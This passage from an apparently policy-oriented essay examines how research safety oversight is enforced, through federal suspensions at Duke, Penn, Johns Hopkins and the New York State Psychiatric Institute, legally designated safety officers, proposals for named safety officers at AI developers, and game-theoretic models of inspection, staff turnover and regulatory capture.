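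Hammond was a critic of the system, but other evidence supports part of his complaint. Researchers surveyed hundreds of IBCs in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Many of those that replied broke NIH's rules by not training their members, and many broke them by approving research without the full committee. In the 2010 survey, nearly 30 institutions had no formal process to ensure that the relevant experiments reached an IBC, and the committees that did not reply may well have been worse.

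During the Covid-19 pandemic, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for committee minutes. After six weeks, none had supplied any. Four eventually did and let a reporter attend a meeting, and a fifth had its minutes ready after almost five months. The three meetings Undark observed involved real discussion of risks. At Columbia, for example, a community member asked whether a laboratory could keep two dangerous coronaviruses from mixing. A committee can evidently be slow to release its minutes and still review risks seriously.

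NIH does not audit institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), and an NIH official told Undark that auditing was not really a funder's role. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* sets no minimum number of meetings. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a longtime critic, thinks lax oversight is to be expected when institutions review their own research. He wants an independent agency to enforce binding rules. Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant, replied that institutions have strong reasons to avoid trouble and that, in her experience, weak programs are rare.

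The history of Virginia Tech's IBC gives some support to both. In or soon after 2007, NIH found that the committee was not working properly. NIH then made the members review all the relevant research on campus again. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist who had recently joined, later became the chair. While he was seeking tenure, which required the approval of senior colleagues, he was telling senior researchers that their work did not meet the standard. Some of these conversations became confrontational. He nevertheless concluded that IBCs can work if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university.

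Adelman's position shows the weakness of enforcement by peers. A junior scientist on the committee may understand a project well enough to see the danger, but may need the PI's vote or recommendation a year later. Appointing a senior chair would be safer. A rule that committee service cannot count against anyone's tenure would also help, though it would be hard to enforce.

Boston puts part of the decision outside the institution by requiring an independent committee, convened by the city's public health commission, to approve research in laboratories at the two highest containment levels. Boston University's head of research compliance told Undark that the local rules slowed research and did not necessarily make it safer.

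NIH has chosen instead to make the committees' work public. According to a draft template for IBC minutes (NIH, 2026), institutions must now post the minutes of meetings held since June 1, 2025, and may not remove the names of principal investigators. Anyone can therefore check whether a committee meets, whereas Hammond had to send 390 letters to find out. The template has a place for incidents and noncompliance, but its sample votes are only to approve a project, approve it with conditions or defer it, not to suspend it.

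## Federal suspension of a whole institution's research

IRBs can suspend studies, but sometimes the IRB itself has failed. The federal government can then impose a much larger sanction by stopping almost all of an institution's research on people at once. It did this at Duke University in 1999, Johns Hopkins University in 2001 and the New York State Psychiatric Institute in 2023. In 2000 it stopped a smaller group of trials at the University of Pennsylvania.

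### A promise that the government can suspend

An institution that wants federal money for research on people must first give the government an assurance, which is an agreement to follow the rules on protecting participants. If the government suspends the assurance, research that needs IRB review effectively stops, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). The government can also restrict an assurance by attaching conditions or stopping only some of the research.

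In the 1990s the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR) oversaw assurances. It was a small office within NIH, so it answered to officials whose main job was to fund research. The government later replaced it with the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which is outside NIH, in the office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS). The FDA can separately stop trials of experimental treatments by imposing a clinical hold.

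### Duke's five months of warnings

OPRR made a random visit to Duke's medical center in December 1998 and two days later sent a list of 22 deficiencies and concerns. The Cancer Letter's *NIH Orders Duke Medical Center To Stop Enrollment In Human Research Studies* (1999) reports, from the agency's letters, that a single IRB oversaw about 2,000 studies and that two of its voting members had a conflict of interest because they ran the university's grants office. OPRR immediately restricted Duke's assurance, although nobody had died there. Duke had to stop enrolling people in any study whose IRB file lacked the grant application or contradicted it, and it suspended enrollment in 11 projects.

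Duke sent three reports over the next four months, and OPRR found them all inadequate. On February 1, the chancellor for health affairs wrote that the grants officials had stopped voting, but they had voted at meetings in January and that same day. Duke had "defined" a second IRB but did not expect it to have trained members until July or August. On May 10, 1999, OPRR suspended the assurance.

Duke then moved much faster. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999), a 12-member task force wrote a new plan, and OPRR lifted the suspension after four days. Duke promised to have the second IRB by June 1, train its members better and report every quarter. The chancellor admitted that "we should have done it faster."

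The suspension of Duke's research was close to a textbook use of a top sanction, because OPRR had tried persuasion and a partial restriction first and restored the assurance as soon as Duke cooperated. But one Duke researcher wished that OPRR had told the university to act "now-or else". The warnings had gone to the chancellor, so the scientists who lost their studies may not have known about them.

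Duke Health's *Duke Medical Center Acts to Strengthen Procedures for Human Subject Studies* stressed that the suspension was not about improper care of participants. *A suitable case for treatment* (1999), an editorial in Nature, agreed that the lapses were procedural but called the decision salutary. The editorial's case is strong, because a regulator should not wait for a death before using its top sanction.

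### Two deaths, at Penn and Hopkins

Jesse Gelsinger, 18, died in September 1999 in a trial at Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. The FDA stopped that trial at once and began an inspection in November. In January 2000 it put all eight of the institute's gene therapy studies on clinical hold. The FDA (2000) explained that the deficiencies found in one study raised substantial concerns about the others.

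The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Experts debate FDA charges impact* (2000) reports that only five of the eight studies were active, and that the FDA listed 18 possible violations. For example, the researchers had enrolled at least one ineligible patient and had not reported monkey deaths in earlier tests until after Gelsinger died. The institute admitted some lapses but denied that they caused his death, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*.

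The FDA did not start with escalating warnings in this case, but it had less reason to, since a participant had already died and others might have been in danger. The hold was narrower than a suspended assurance but lasted far longer. A year later, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *IHGT seeks permission to restart 2 trials* (2001), Penn planned to drop six of the trials and was asking to resume two. The provost said the scientific rationale for many of the trials had passed.

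Penn also restricted the institute's director, James Wilson, to laboratory and animal research. The FDA (2002) accused him of repeatedly and deliberately breaking its rules, and treated this as grounds for barring him from testing new drugs on people. Unlike the halt to his colleagues' trials, these measures targeted the person the FDA held responsible.

Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in a Hopkins study of how airways relax, died in 2001 after inhaling hexamethonium. The Office for Human Research Protections (2001) found that neither the investigators nor the IRB had obtained published research linking the drug to lung damage, although a routine database search would have found it. The first volunteer to inhale the drug had been coughing and short of breath for eight days. The investigators did not promptly report these symptoms, and they gave the drug to others before that volunteer had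 recovered.

OHRP also found that Hopkins's IRBs never discussed most new studies at a meeting, and that the medical school had no minutes for 18 of its last 21 IRB meetings. On July 19, 2001, OHRP suspended the assurance covering the medical school and six affiliated institutions. The suspension affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 patients and volunteers, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*.

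In October 2000, OHRP had warned Hopkins that reviews of ongoing research had to be substantive and that board members with a conflict of interest should leave the room for votes. Hopkins answered in December, but OHRP had not replied when it suspended the assurance almost seven months later.

The Office for Human Research Protections (2001) pointed out in its defense that Hopkins's answer had not shown how much research was skipping full review. OHRP had learned this only by visiting, reading files and listening to tapes of meetings. This justifies the suspension but not OHRP's earlier failure to reply to Hopkins, because tit-for-tat depends on a regulator that responds. News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* reported that Hopkins called the suspension "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", of which only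 "precipitous" seems partly fair.

OHRP reinstated the assurance on July 22, a day after Hopkins submitted a plan that included another IRB, more training and new procedures. Studies could resume if a full IRB meeting had properly reviewed them in the past year, or if they had received the quicker review that was all they needed. The rest had to wait for a full meeting. OHRP had just found that most studies needing such a meeting had never had a real one, so many researchers probably had to stop work for much longer than the three days of the suspension.

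### Eighteen months in New York

In 2021 a participant in a trial at the New York State Psychiatric Institute died by suicide. The trial tested whether L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, could relieve depression in older adults. People already taking antidepressants were not eligible, but the Office for Human Research Protections (2023) reported that researchers had taken some participants off their medication so they could join. Neither the approved protocol nor the consent form mentioned this. The participant who died had been taken off medication and then given a placebo.

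The institute's IRB suspended enrollment in the trial that August. In October, the National Institute of Mental Health, which had funded the trial, suspended work with participants in three other studies by the same investigator. Federal officials then visited the institute, and NIH made it hire outside auditors. The investigator left, and all his HHS-funded research stopped. But the institute kept reporting violations in other people's studies, most recently in May 2023. Four more investigators had enrolled people whose eligibility they could not confirm, or had failed to follow the safeguards in their protocols.

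The institute paused all its research on people on June 12, 2023. Eleven days later OHRP restricted the institute's assurance and stopped all its HHS-funded research on people. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS suspends research at New York psychiatric hospital*, the institute halted 417 studies. Of the four cases, this one has the clearest escalation. The smaller sanctions had dealt with one scientist, and the violations continued after he was gone, so OHRP had good reason to sanction the whole institution.

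The restriction lasted until January 10, 2025. Duke and Hopkins had regained their assurances by submitting satisfactory plans, but the psychiatric institute had to do more. Under the new arrangements HHS describes, an outside IRB took over the institute's studies while the institute rebuilt its own IRB. Before a study starts recruiting, staff check that the researchers' plans match the approved protocol. Monitors return after the first participant enrolls, after the third, and six months after the first. If an outside compliance body has concerns about their findings, the principal investigator has to stop enrolling people while a governance board reviews the study.

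HHS closed the investigation in April 2025 but required monthly reports at least through December 2026. OHRP also intended to visit again, "resources permitting."

| | Duke | Penn's gene therapy institute | Johns Hopkins | New York State Psychiatric Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | A random visit | A death | A death | A death, then violations in other studies |
| Earlier federal steps | Letters and a partial restriction | A stop to the trial in which the participant died | A warning letter | Suspended studies, a visit and outside audits |
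| Studies stopped | About 2,000 | 8, of which 5 were active | About 2,400 | 417, including those the institute paused itself |
| Duration | 4 days | More than a year | 3 days, but longer for studies without proper review | More than 18 months |

### The pause at Fort Detrick

The government can also stop research in its own laboratories without suspending an assurance. On April 29, 2025, HHS ordered a "safety stand-down" at NIH's Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which studies Ebola and other deadly diseases. HHS attributed the pause to contract staff problems that had compromised safety. An unnamed source told Fox News that safety incidents had been occurring there since the previous administration.

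In March 2026, three members of Congress wrote to HHS to ask when the stand-down had ended, what the investigation had found and whether any safety procedures had changed (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). They assumed that HHS had lifted the stand-down, but WFMD, a local broadcaster, reported that month that the laboratory was still largely inactive. NIH had also reorganized the laboratory, amid reports that biodefense research was becoming a lower priority.

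A top sanction can warn other laboratories only if they can tell what led to it and what would end it. At Fort Detrick, even the local members of Congress still did not know these things after almost a year. The change in research priorities also makes it hard to tell how much of the laboratory's inactivity is due to safety concerns.

In July 2019, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ordered a separate Army laboratory at Fort Detrick to stop its work on dangerous pathogens. The restrictions had been lifted by the end of March 2020, according to Roll Call's *Partial safety ban lifted at Army bio lab, lawmakers say* (2020).

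### Did other institutions take the threat seriously?

Before Duke, the threat of a suspended assurance was remote. The Cancer Letter reported that OPRR had ordered institutions to halt enrollment only four times in the previous decade. Suppose a second IRB costs a university $500,000 a year and a shutdown would cost it $5 million. A university that cares only about money will set up the IRB only if the chance of a shutdown is above 10 percent a year. With so few shutdowns nationwide, the chance for any one university was far lower.

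The chance of suspension is much higher for a university that has received a warning letter. The cheapest strategy may therefore be to neglect the IRB until a letter arrives and then fix it quickly. Duke did not fix its IRB quickly enough after its warning.

The threat became more believable after Duke. Within a year, OPRR and the FDA halted some or all clinical research at seven other centers, and the Institute of Medicine observed that research administrators were paying more attention to IRBs than they had in two decades. But this attention did not always lead to repairs. OPRR had told Duke in December 1998 that it needed more than one IRB for its volume of research. In July 2001, OHRP told Hopkins's medical school that its two IRBs were also too few and found the same superficial review of ongoing studies, although Hopkins had had two years to learn from Duke and had received a letter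 of its own.

NIH later suspended seven grants in Duke's psychiatry department over concerns about participants' safety, Akst reports in *NIH Suspended Duke University Grants Amid Misconduct Allegations*, citing an NIH letter of March 2018. Michael Carome, who had signed OPRR's letters to Duke, told Medscape Medical News' *Grants to Duke Suspended Amid Concern for Patient Safety* that the case was reminiscent of 1998 and 1999. One suspension could not reasonably be expected to protect participants for two decades. This time, at least, NIH used a smaller sanction that left the rest of the university alone.

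### Patients in other trials

When the government suspends an assurance, it also stops studies that nobody has criticized. A Duke cardiologist had to send home a patient with chest pains on the first day of an experimental therapy. Duke's cancer doctors turned away patients who had not yet signed consent forms, and one told The Cancer Letter that he had no treatment outside a trial to offer some of them. The dean of Hopkins's medical school made the same complaint in 2001.

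Regulators tried to limit this harm by letting people already in a study at Duke, Hopkins and the psychiatric institute continue if it was in their best interests. This did little for patients who were about to enroll, although OHRP let Hopkins request exceptions in extraordinary cases. OHRP also made the New York institute explain how it would meet the clinical needs of participants whose studies had stopped, and asked it to tell those participants why the studies had stopped.

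The suspensions may have been right despite these harms, because patients in the other trials were relying on the same IRB, and an experimental therapy may harm them as well as help them. But the argument for stopping all research is stronger where investigators have found dangerous conduct in several studies, as in New York, than where they have found mainly poor procedures, as at Duke, whose patients were fortunate that the suspension was short.

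A narrower sanction, such as suspending only the worst studies, would also have punished scientists rather than the people who controlled the budget. OHRP found the members and staff of Hopkins's IRBs sincere, dedicated and probably overburdened. They could not hire more staff or create another IRB themselves, so the dean had to fix the shortage.

### More paperwork or better protection?

The suspensions led the institutions to put more staff and money into oversight. Duke and Hopkins each added an IRB. Before the investigation at the psychiatric institute, one director had been doing work previously split between two, and the number of IRB analysts had fallen. After it began, the institute created a compliance office with three full-time staff, hired experts for key positions and paid an outside firm to monitor its work. Duke's leaders also proposed that research grants cover the time faculty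 spend on IRBs, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Medical Center officials push federal oversight agency* (2000).

Some of the paperwork that the suspensions produced also did little for participants. Hopkins's IRBs met almost every working day in late July 2001 to review the suspended studies. The Office for Human Research Protections (2001) examined the results that October and found that one IRB had approved a study after its investigator remarked, "you don't have the whole protocol." One member considered the consent form inaccurate but thought it was "not worth holding up the study to fix it." At another meeting, an IRB approved cancer trials without a cancer specialist present. The IRBs used a checklist for consent forms but still passed one that did not describe several of the study's procedures and risks.

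The pressure to reopen probably made this worse. Careful review keeps suspended studies waiting longer, so a suspension meant to improve reviews can encourage reviewers to rush them.

However, OHRP knew about these conversations only because Hopkins, which until recently had no minutes for most meetings, was now keeping verbatim transcripts. OHRP even suggested that Hopkins consider alternatives to transcripts. The extra paperwork let an outsider see that the reviews were still bad and demand improvements. OHRP also singled out one Hopkins IRB, the one that had approved Roche's study, for the quality of its reviews since the suspension.

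OHRP's letters describe procedures and staffing but do not compare injuries before and after, so they do not show whether participants became safer. The monitoring in New York is the most promising change because researchers there had enrolled ineligible people without the IRB's knowledge. A monitor who checks the first participant's eligibility could catch this before a second one enrolls.

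## Safety officers whose duties are set by law

Hopkins's overburdened IRB members had no power to hire more staff. A law can settle such matters in advance by requiring an organization to appoint a designated officer (a named employee with legal duties or powers) and by setting out what the employer owes that person.

Naming one person conflicts with what some safety staff learn to do. Gillum writes in Issues in Science and Technology that a class he took as a student discussed how to use the biosafety committee so that a decision would not seem to come from a single person. This protects an officer from an angry professor, but it can also leave nobody responsible. A designated officer has less protection but can truthfully tell the professor that the law leaves no choice.

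### Four posts compared

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires hospitals and others that use radioactive material in medicine to appoint a radiation safety officer. Under the rule, as reproduced on FindLaw, the officer agrees in writing to be responsible for the radiation protection program, and management must put the officer's authority in writing and provide enough time, resources and "organizational freedom" to find problems, start repairs and stop unsafe operations. The officer can delegate tasks but not the authority. NRC's *Records of authority and responsibilities for radiation protection programs* requires the employer to keep the signed documents for as long as it holds the licence. An officer overruled by a manager can therefore point to a document that management signed, which Texas Tech's "consultants" could not do.

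Institutions that hold select agents, such as anthrax bacteria, must name a responsible official as a condition of registration. The rule, as published on FindLaw, requires the official to be physically present at the institution and to have every registered room inspected each year. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* adds that the official should have access to senior managers and be able to make or influence budget decisions, for example on repairs to containment equipment. Similar influence would have helped the members of Hopkins's IRB.

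In the European Union, a drug manufacturer needs a "qualified person" to certify every batch of medicine. Articles 37 to 39 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) create the post of data protection officer. Public authorities must appoint one, as must organizations whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or processing large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records.

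| | Radiation safety officer | Responsible official | Qualified person | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By management, with the officer's written consent | By the institution, with government approval after an FBI security check | By the manufacturer, which cannot get a licence without one | By the organization, which gives the regulator the officer's contact details |
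| Qualifications | Training and experience set by the NRC | Knowledge of the select agent rules | A relevant degree and usually two years' experience | Expert knowledge of data protection |
| Access to leadership | Enough authority and freedom to do the job | Expected in official guidance | Not specified, but the employer must enable the work | Reports to the highest level of management |
| Power to halt or release | Can stop unsafe operations | No express power to stop work, but must ensure compliance | No batch goes on sale without certification | None |
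| Protection from dismissal | None specific to the post | None specific to the post | None, but the regulator must hear at once of an unexpected replacement | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job |
| Personal liability | NRC action for deliberate misconduct | Civil and criminal penalties | Suspension and discipline, and whatever national law adds | The organization answers for breaches of the GDPR |
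| Duties to the regulator | None in the rule that creates the post | Must report certain pathogens and failures immediately | Keeps a register that inspectors can read | Cooperates and serves as the contact |

The data protection officer has the best protection against dismissal but no power to stop anything. The qualified person can keep a medicine off the market by refusing to sign, but the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) does not forbid the employer to fire them for it. In practice, qualified persons have some protection because they are hard to replace. The directive requires the manufacturer to have one available "permanently and continuously", so a manufacturer that fires one needs a successor with the right degree and experience. It also has to explain itself to a regulator who already knows that something happened.

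The radiation safety officer has a similar safeguard, since a hospital generally needs the NRC to amend its licence before it changes officers. The hospital can use a qualified temporary officer for up to 60 days a year. The NRC proposed a longer period in *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing* (July 2026), and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for March 31, 2027. The change would sensibly help a clinic whose only officer resigns, but it would also give a hospital that has pushed out an awkward officer more time before the NRC must approve the next one. The same proposal would require fewer hospitals to have a radiation safety committee, on which the officer sits with a representative of management.

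The responsible official has the strongest link to the government. If a laboratory treats a pathogen to kill it and sends the sample elsewhere, and the official then learns that some of the pathogen survived, the official must tell federal authorities immediately by phone or email, even if the dean disagrees. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a similar reporting duty for compliance heads whose managers overruled them, but the official's duty covers failures in the laboratory, not disputes with the dean.

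### One vaccine batch from import to release

Suppose an Irish company imports a batch of live vaccine from a country whose controls the EU has not arranged to rely on. The batch goes into quarantine. The company has to identify everything in it, measure at least all the active substances, and run any other test the vaccine's marketing authorization requires.

The qualified person then checks whether the batch was made as the authorization describes. According to *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force*, a summary of the EU's guidance on batch release, the qualified person must ensure 21 further things, including that the starting materials meet requirements and that their supply chain is known. Colleagues can do this work, as long as the qualified person has continuing assurance that they can be relied on. The guidance reserves only a few duties for the qualified person, and most are formal,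 such as recording the certification in a register.

If the records show that one filling step ran too long, the guidance gives the qualified person discretion to certify the batch, provided the vaccine still meets its registered specifications and the company has properly investigated the mistake. They may not certify the batch if it fails a specification.

For live vaccines and some others, an EU member state may also have an official laboratory test samples from each batch before release. The final draft of the EU's replacement directive (Council of the EU, 2026) gives the laboratory 30 days, or 60 if necessary.

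Finally, the qualified person signs the register, which inspectors can consult for at least five years, and the company moves the vaccine into saleable stock. If the company sells some of the batch in France, the signed reports go with it and nobody has to repeat the import tests.

The European Parliament gave the replacement rules final approval on November 25, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). They should apply from 2028, according to the timeline in the European Medicines Agency's *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*. They keep the role of qualified person and expand its duties. Where a company makes medicine at several small sites under one central site, the central site's qualified person will have to supervise and visit all of them. The draft requires resources to match the number of sites,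 which is wise because the qualified person would otherwise sign off on more work they had not seen.

### Why a required signature is stronger than a power to stop

A radiation safety officer who wants to stop an unsafe procedure has to notice it, judge it serious and confront someone. If the officer is busy, on leave or reluctant to start a dispute, the work continues, whereas a vaccine stays in quarantine if the qualified person does not act.

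Suppose an officer with the power to stop dangerous activities looks closely at 20 percent of them, recognizes the danger in 80 percent of those, and resists pressure to let the activity proceed in half of the cases where the danger is recognized. The officer stops 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 8 percent of dangerous activities. If nothing can start until the officer has examined it and signed, the officer looks at all of them and stops 40 percent, with the same expertise and the same resistance to pressure.

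The advantage depends on the officer reading what they sign. An officer who approves 80 percent of the files unread is back at 8 percent, though every dangerous activity now has a signature. This is a real risk because the qualified person relies on colleagues.

If one qualified person refuses a batch, a manufacturer that has several might also take it to another. The select agent rules avoid this problem because, as the Federal Select Agent Program explains, an institution can have only one responsible official at a time. An approved alternate covers absences.

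Release requirements also delay safe work, and they require a clear point at which something is ready to inspect. A vaccine batch, which also has a written specification, reaches such a point, but laboratory research mostly doesn't. An IRB's approval works like a signature at the start of a study, but researchers at the New York State Psychiatric Institute departed from what the IRB had approved once the study was under way. Research therefore also needs someone with the power to stop work in progress.

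### What personal liability does to judgment

A signature frightens people more if they can lose their career over it. That may be the point, but the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a sound batch is worth 1 unit to patients and a bad one costs them 19. Releasing the batch helps patients on average if the chance that it is bad, p, satisfies

(1 − p) × 1 > p × 19

which means that p must be below 5 percent. Now suppose the qualified person gains 1 unit of goodwill from the employer by releasing a sound batch. If a bad one would cost them only 4 units, they will sign until p reaches 20 percent. If it would cost them 99, they will refuse above 1 percent, and patients will go without some medicine that they would have been better off having. Liability improves the first person's decisions and spoils the second's.

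Direct evidence on safety officers is scarce, so the best guide is research on other professionals. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (2005), by David Studdert and colleagues, reports a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. About 93 percent said they practiced defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary tests, and 42 percent had recently restricted their practice in ways such as giving up risky procedures or avoiding complicated patients. These figures may be too high, because doctors angry about their insurance premiums had a reason to exaggerate.

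Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber had a better comparison in *Defensive Medicine* (2019). American soldiers treated at military hospitals cannot sue for negligence, but family members treated there can. Frakes and Gruber estimated that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5 percent with no measurable harm to patients, so the extra care that lawsuits produced was apparently wasted. But these lawsuits are against the government, so the study is more about exposure to lawsuits than about doctors paying out of their own pockets.

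Some forms of accountability can make people think more carefully. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that this happened when people knew in advance that they would have to justify how they reached a decision to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. When people knew what the audience wanted, they tended to agree with it. Many of the experiments used students, but the finding suggests that a regulator should ask an officer how they reached a decision and should not punish every bad outcome. It also suggests that an officer who answers mainly to a manager with a launch date may tend to agree with that manager.

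An officer can be liable for failing to use a power. In 2014 the US Treasury fined Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, $1 million. It accused him of failing to cut off outlets despite strong signs that they were helping to defraud customers. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. Punishing an officer for not using a power is easier to defend than punishing one who had no power to act, and it gives officers who can stop an activity a reason to do so.

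Recruitment is a serious worry in biosafety. Gillum cites estimates that 54 percent of biosafety professionals are over 50, and a survey that found six times as many officers over 70 as under 30. He does not attribute the shortage of young officers to liability, but he reports that some officers already refuse to share information even with others in the profession, because they fear looking incompetent or losing their jobs over bad publicity. Heavier personal penalties would probably make them more secretive, which matters because officers learn much of the job from one another.

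### Proposals for a named officer at AI developers

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a federal law for the largest AI developers. It would cover companies that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. Each company would have to publish a safety framework that meets federal standards and name an officer responsible for maintaining it and carrying it out.

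The blueprint describes this officer in one sentence, which sets no qualifications, grants no power to stop or release anything, does not restrict dismissal and creates no personal duty to report to the regulator. The officer would accept responsibility, but without the authority and resources that the NRC requires for radiation safety officers, who accept similar responsibility. A company could appoint someone junior and blame them when something went wrong.

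The blueprint's whistleblower protections could strengthen the post, as could its recommendation that developers halt until they resolve any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. If the officer's objection counted as such a dispute, the officer would have nearly the qualified person's power, but ARI does not specify whose objections count. ARI also models developers' quarterly disclosures on the reports that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it does not require executives to certify the disclosures. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs have had to certify public companies' reports personally, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one.

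The main AI laws already passed do little to set safety officers' duties. ARI counts three states that require safety frameworks. California's law requires large developers to describe the internal governance that will ensure they follow their frameworks, but does not require them to name anyone. It does forbid retaliation against employees who manage the risk of serious safety incidents and report certain dangers, which gives them some of the protection a legally defined post would. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to put senior personnel in charge of compliance, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. New York's legislature passed a similar clause in 2025, and the governor signed the bill on condition that legislators rewrite it along the lines of California's law. Some companies have appointed safety officers voluntarily, but they can change those posts whenever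 they like.

The EU's AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, but it does not require any developer of these models to have a safety officer. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why. This duty to the regulator is stronger than the one ARI's officer would have, but the representative is an outsider who mostly handles documents and may be the last to learn of a problem.

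A law that required an AI safety officer to sign before each release would also have to define what the signature certifies. A qualified person can check a vaccine against its specification, but no test can yet show that an advanced AI model is safe. An officer could more honestly certify that the company ran every test it had promised in its framework, gave the full results to the people making the decision, and put the required safeguards in place. The law would also have to specify when the officer must sign. ARI counts a company's internal use of a model as deployment, so under its definition the officer would have to sign before the company's staff began using the model.

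## When staff leave and repeated dealings end

Tit-for-tat depends on someone remembering what the other side did last time. In a research organization, the safety officer who remembers and the scientist they dealt with may both leave before the next inspection. A law that requires a company to have a safety officer doesn't prevent the person in that job from resigning.

### What a departure does to the game

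Scholz assumed that a firm and an agency would almost certainly keep dealing with each other as long as both survived, so the weight d on the next round was essentially the ordinary discount on future money. Inside a university, the players are individual people, and their dealings can end when one of them changes jobs.

Let q be the chance that either the safety officer or the scientist leaves before the next round, and suppose that a replacement knows nothing about the past. A new officer will treat a laboratory the same way whether it complied or cheated under the old one, so nothing that happens after the change can reward compliance or punish evasion. Only the rounds that both people stay for matter, and the weight on the next round falls from d to

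d × (1 − q)

With the payoffs used earlier, d(1 − q) must be at least 2/3, or a scientist who cares only about costs will cheat. If d is 0.95, q can be no higher than 1 − (2/3)/0.95, or about 0.30. If officers and scientists leave independently and at the same rate, q reaches that limit when about 16 percent of each group leaves per round, because the chance that both stay is then 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.70.

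Records and handovers can restore the link between a laboratory's past evasion and a new officer's response. Suppose there is a probability h that the new officer learns of the laboratory's last evasion and acts on it. The weight is then d × (1 − q(1 − h)). If q is 0.5, the weight is only 0.48 without any handover, but 0.71 if half the handovers work, which is just enough.

Even people who never met either side can read a written record. Huising and Silbey recount that after Sheri Sanji, a UCLA technician, died of burns, prosecutors charged the professor over conditions that safety staff had reported to him in writing more than three years earlier. Eastern's oral warnings for minor lapses left no written record, so one officer could treat a repeat offender as a first-time offender even while the officer who gave the first warning still worked there.

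Files help less when the scientist is the one who leaves. The laboratory's record stays behind, so the scientist starts elsewhere with no record unless a reference or a colleague's gossip passes on the history.

### Students, professors and safety staff

Laboratories combine very short stays with very long ones. Suppose that a safety officer stays for ten years on average, and that someone who stays for n years on average has a 1 in n chance of leaving in any one year. With a d of 0.95 and one inspection a year, the officer's dealings with different people look like this:

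| | Assumed average stay | Chance that both this person and the officer stay another year | Weight on the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher | 2 years | 45% | 0.43 |
| Doctoral student | 5 years | 72% | 0.68 |
| PI | 25 years | 86% | 0.82 |

Only the PI is comfortably above the threshold of 0.67. This supports making PIs answer for what their students do, since the PI will probably still be there at the next inspection, although the PI is also the person best able to ignore the officer.

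The calculation treats departures as random, but students usually know roughly when they will finish. Against an officer who sticks to tit-for-tat, a purely self-interested student with a d of 0.95 would cheat only in the final round, when nobody can punish them afterward. People are most tempted to leave unlabeled bottles for others in the last weeks before a move. A safety office could inspect each bench before its owner leaves.

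At Eastern, a student, postdoctoral researcher or technician served as each laboratory's safety representative and checked it every week. The representative knew the most about the laboratory's small lapses but was likely to leave soon, and that knowledge would be lost because the checks were never entered in the university's database. Bad habits lasted longer because scientists taught them to their students, as they did with the rules about sinks.

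Safety staff vary more in how long they stay. Eastern's head of radiation protection had been there for over 25 years, while some of the new coordinators left within months. Gillum cites estimates that more than half of biosafety professionals are over 50, so retirement may become the main way their offices lose knowledge.

### The case for rotating inspectors

Governments that rotate inspectors deliberately end the repeated dealings that tit-for-tat needs. They do it partly because, as Ayres and Braithwaite explain, a long relationship makes corruption more profitable and less risky. An inspector can collect a bribe every year instead of once, and both sides have time to learn whether the other will keep quiet. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest looking for police corruption in the squad that deals with illegal gambling or prostitution, whose officers see the same lawbreakers repeatedly, rather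 than in the burglary squad.

In the study of 96 Australian agencies, corruption was more likely in those that both cooperated closely with an industry and punished it regularly. Ayres and Braithwaite call the data highly speculative, but the logic is sound, since nobody needs to bribe an inspector for leniency if that inspector never punishes anyone.

University safety officers are more likely to become too sympathetic than to take bribes. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, show how sympathy changes an enforcer's payoffs. Suppose the officer's payoffs are also 5, 3, 1 and 0. An officer who feels bad about being harsh to a careful laboratory might get 4 from doing so instead of 5. This sympathy is useful because it lowers the weight the officer must put on the future in order to cooperate from 2/3 to 1/3. But if the officer minds being cheated so little that the sucker's payoff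 rises from 0 to above 1, the officer no longer gains by getting strict with a cheat, and the laboratory can evade forever.

It is harder to establish whether real inspectors drift in this direction. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied Australian nursing home inspectors and found three separate forms of capture: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with homes' difficulties in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough in their attitudes. The other two forms were associated with hoping to get an industry job, but not with having held one.

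However, neither these attitudes nor their careers explained much about how tough inspectors were in practice. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on the situation and is not a fixed trait of people with industry ties. They considered it a flawed policy to ban hiring inspectors from the industry or to ban inspectors from moving to it. Their evidence supports their view of bans better than it supports any particular remedy.

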